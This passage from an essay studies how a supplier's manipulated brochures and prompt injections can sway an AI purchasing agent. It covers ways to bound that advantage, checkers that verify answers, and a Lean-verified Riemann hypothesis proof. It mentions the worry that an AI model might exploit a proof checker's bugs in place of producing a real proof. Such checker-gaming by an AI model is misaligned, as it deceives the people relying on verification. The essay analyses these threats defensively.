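The definition is partly circular, because deciding whether a change leaves the correct answer unchanged can require knowing that answer, and a company that knew it wouldn't need the agent. But the experiments on sellers' wording showed that restating the same fact can reveal that B gains from wording, even if nobody knows which supplier is best. Such tests can't measure the company's loss.

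To measure the loss, the company can invent test purchases with known answers, for example by making A cheaper, faster and better guaranteed than its rivals. It can then calculate both quantities. The results apply to real purchases only if those resemble the tests, and B may look for cases the tests didn't cover. The definition is therefore much better suited to testing an agent before use than to judging a purchase it has already made.

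The definition must also settle whether to count false claims, such as B's promise of delivery in 4 days, because no agent could detect them from the brochures alone. The company can calculate B's advantage once with lies in the set of moves and once without. If the advantage is high only when lies are included, the company should insist on binding quotes, since a better model would believe the lie too.

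Adversaries also don't announce their goals. In the laptop purchase this matters little, because the company can calculate an advantage for each of the three suppliers and for a thief. For an agent with a wider range of actions, it could instead assume the worst goal. In quantitative information flow, capacity is a comparable worst case. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) defines it as the supremum of leakage over gain functions, over the probabilities of the secrets, or over both. If the adversary's utility can be any function with values between 0 and 1, its largest possible gain from a move is

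½ Σ_y |P(Y(m) = y) − P(Y(m₀) = y)|

This worst-case measure is the statistical distance between the agent's outputs with and without the move. B's altered brochure lowers A's share from 80% to 35% and raises B's from 20% to 65%, so the distance is again 0.45. But the distance would also be 0.45 if the same number of orders had moved from A to C, and it is 0.15 for A's helpful reminder. Using the worst case accounts for goals that nobody thought of, but the result no longer depends on whom the change served.

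The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can measure the supremum. The company can easily estimate the effect of one brochure, since 400 runs of each version would give the figure of 0.45 to within about 0.06 with 95% confidence. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) similarly estimates an adversary's expected gain from samples of a system's behaviour. But 0.45 is B's true advantage only because the example assumes that B can't write a better brochure. A real company would never know that, so its tests can show that B's advantage is at least 0.45 but not that it is no higher.

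An upper limit has to come from the system's design. If the payment program can pay only A, B or C, a thief with no account on file has no advantage, whatever the model does. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves more generally that no injection can add a leak if, before the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. The theorem covers every model, provided that each injection makes a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. Limits like these apply to what an agent can do, so they give the company little help with B, whose advantage could still be as high as 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 in a system that pays only approved suppliers.

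### Answers that anyone can check

Some tasks need none of these measurements, because a user can check the answer without trusting whoever produced it. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed this idea for ordinary programs. *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* (Mori and Itoh) traces its origins to interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. A checker runs alongside a program and, with high probability, accepts an answer if the program is correct and rejects the answer if it is wrong.

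Matrix multiplication is a simple example. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. A wrong C fails the test at least half the time, so the chance that it passes 20 independent tests is less than one in a million. That probability comes from the checker's own random choices, so the bound holds even if someone who poisoned the program chose exactly which products it got wrong. The adversary's advantage in getting a wrong product accepted is therefore tiny for every move, including those made during training. The adversary could still make the program useless by having it return only wrong answers, but the user would notice.

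This depends on the task having a suitable structure, as does the backdoor removal of Goldwasser and colleagues. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, which are language models trained to answer a fixed verifier's questions about each of their answers. The guarantee against accepting false answers must hold for every possible prover, including a malicious one. How often the model convinces the verifier of true answers is measured only on typical questions, because rejecting a true answer makes the system less useful but not less safe.

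Mathematical proofs are the best example. In a formal proof, a computer checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Nobody could read all that in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The certification didn't depend on whether Claude was honest or on what was in its training data.

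The communities checked that the formal statement was correct, that the code compiled, that it proved that exact statement, and that the proof was valid. Several independent checkers accepted an inert copy of the proof, which couldn't run any malicious code hidden in the original files. Separately, Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* compiling all 175,187 files and confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

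A checker can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had never seen an AI attempt this unless someone asked it to. He responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its correctness, and it was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

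The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The attempted statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would expose this slip, because nobody can prove a false statement, but not one that made the statement true and weaker than intended.

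Reading a statement can take a lot of work. According to Xena, a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. Xena also examined a large release of AI-generated mathematics by OpenAI and found that, of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

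The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because whoever wrote the proof could not have adjusted the formal statement to suit it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* over a year before the proof existed, and experts had vetted the version in Lean's standard library.

The laptop purchase has no statement like that. Someone could write a Lean proof that B is the best supplier if a year of warranty is worth $100, since B would then effectively cost $830 and A $850. The proof would be valid even if B had written it. But if the company values a year of warranty at $50, it should still buy from A.
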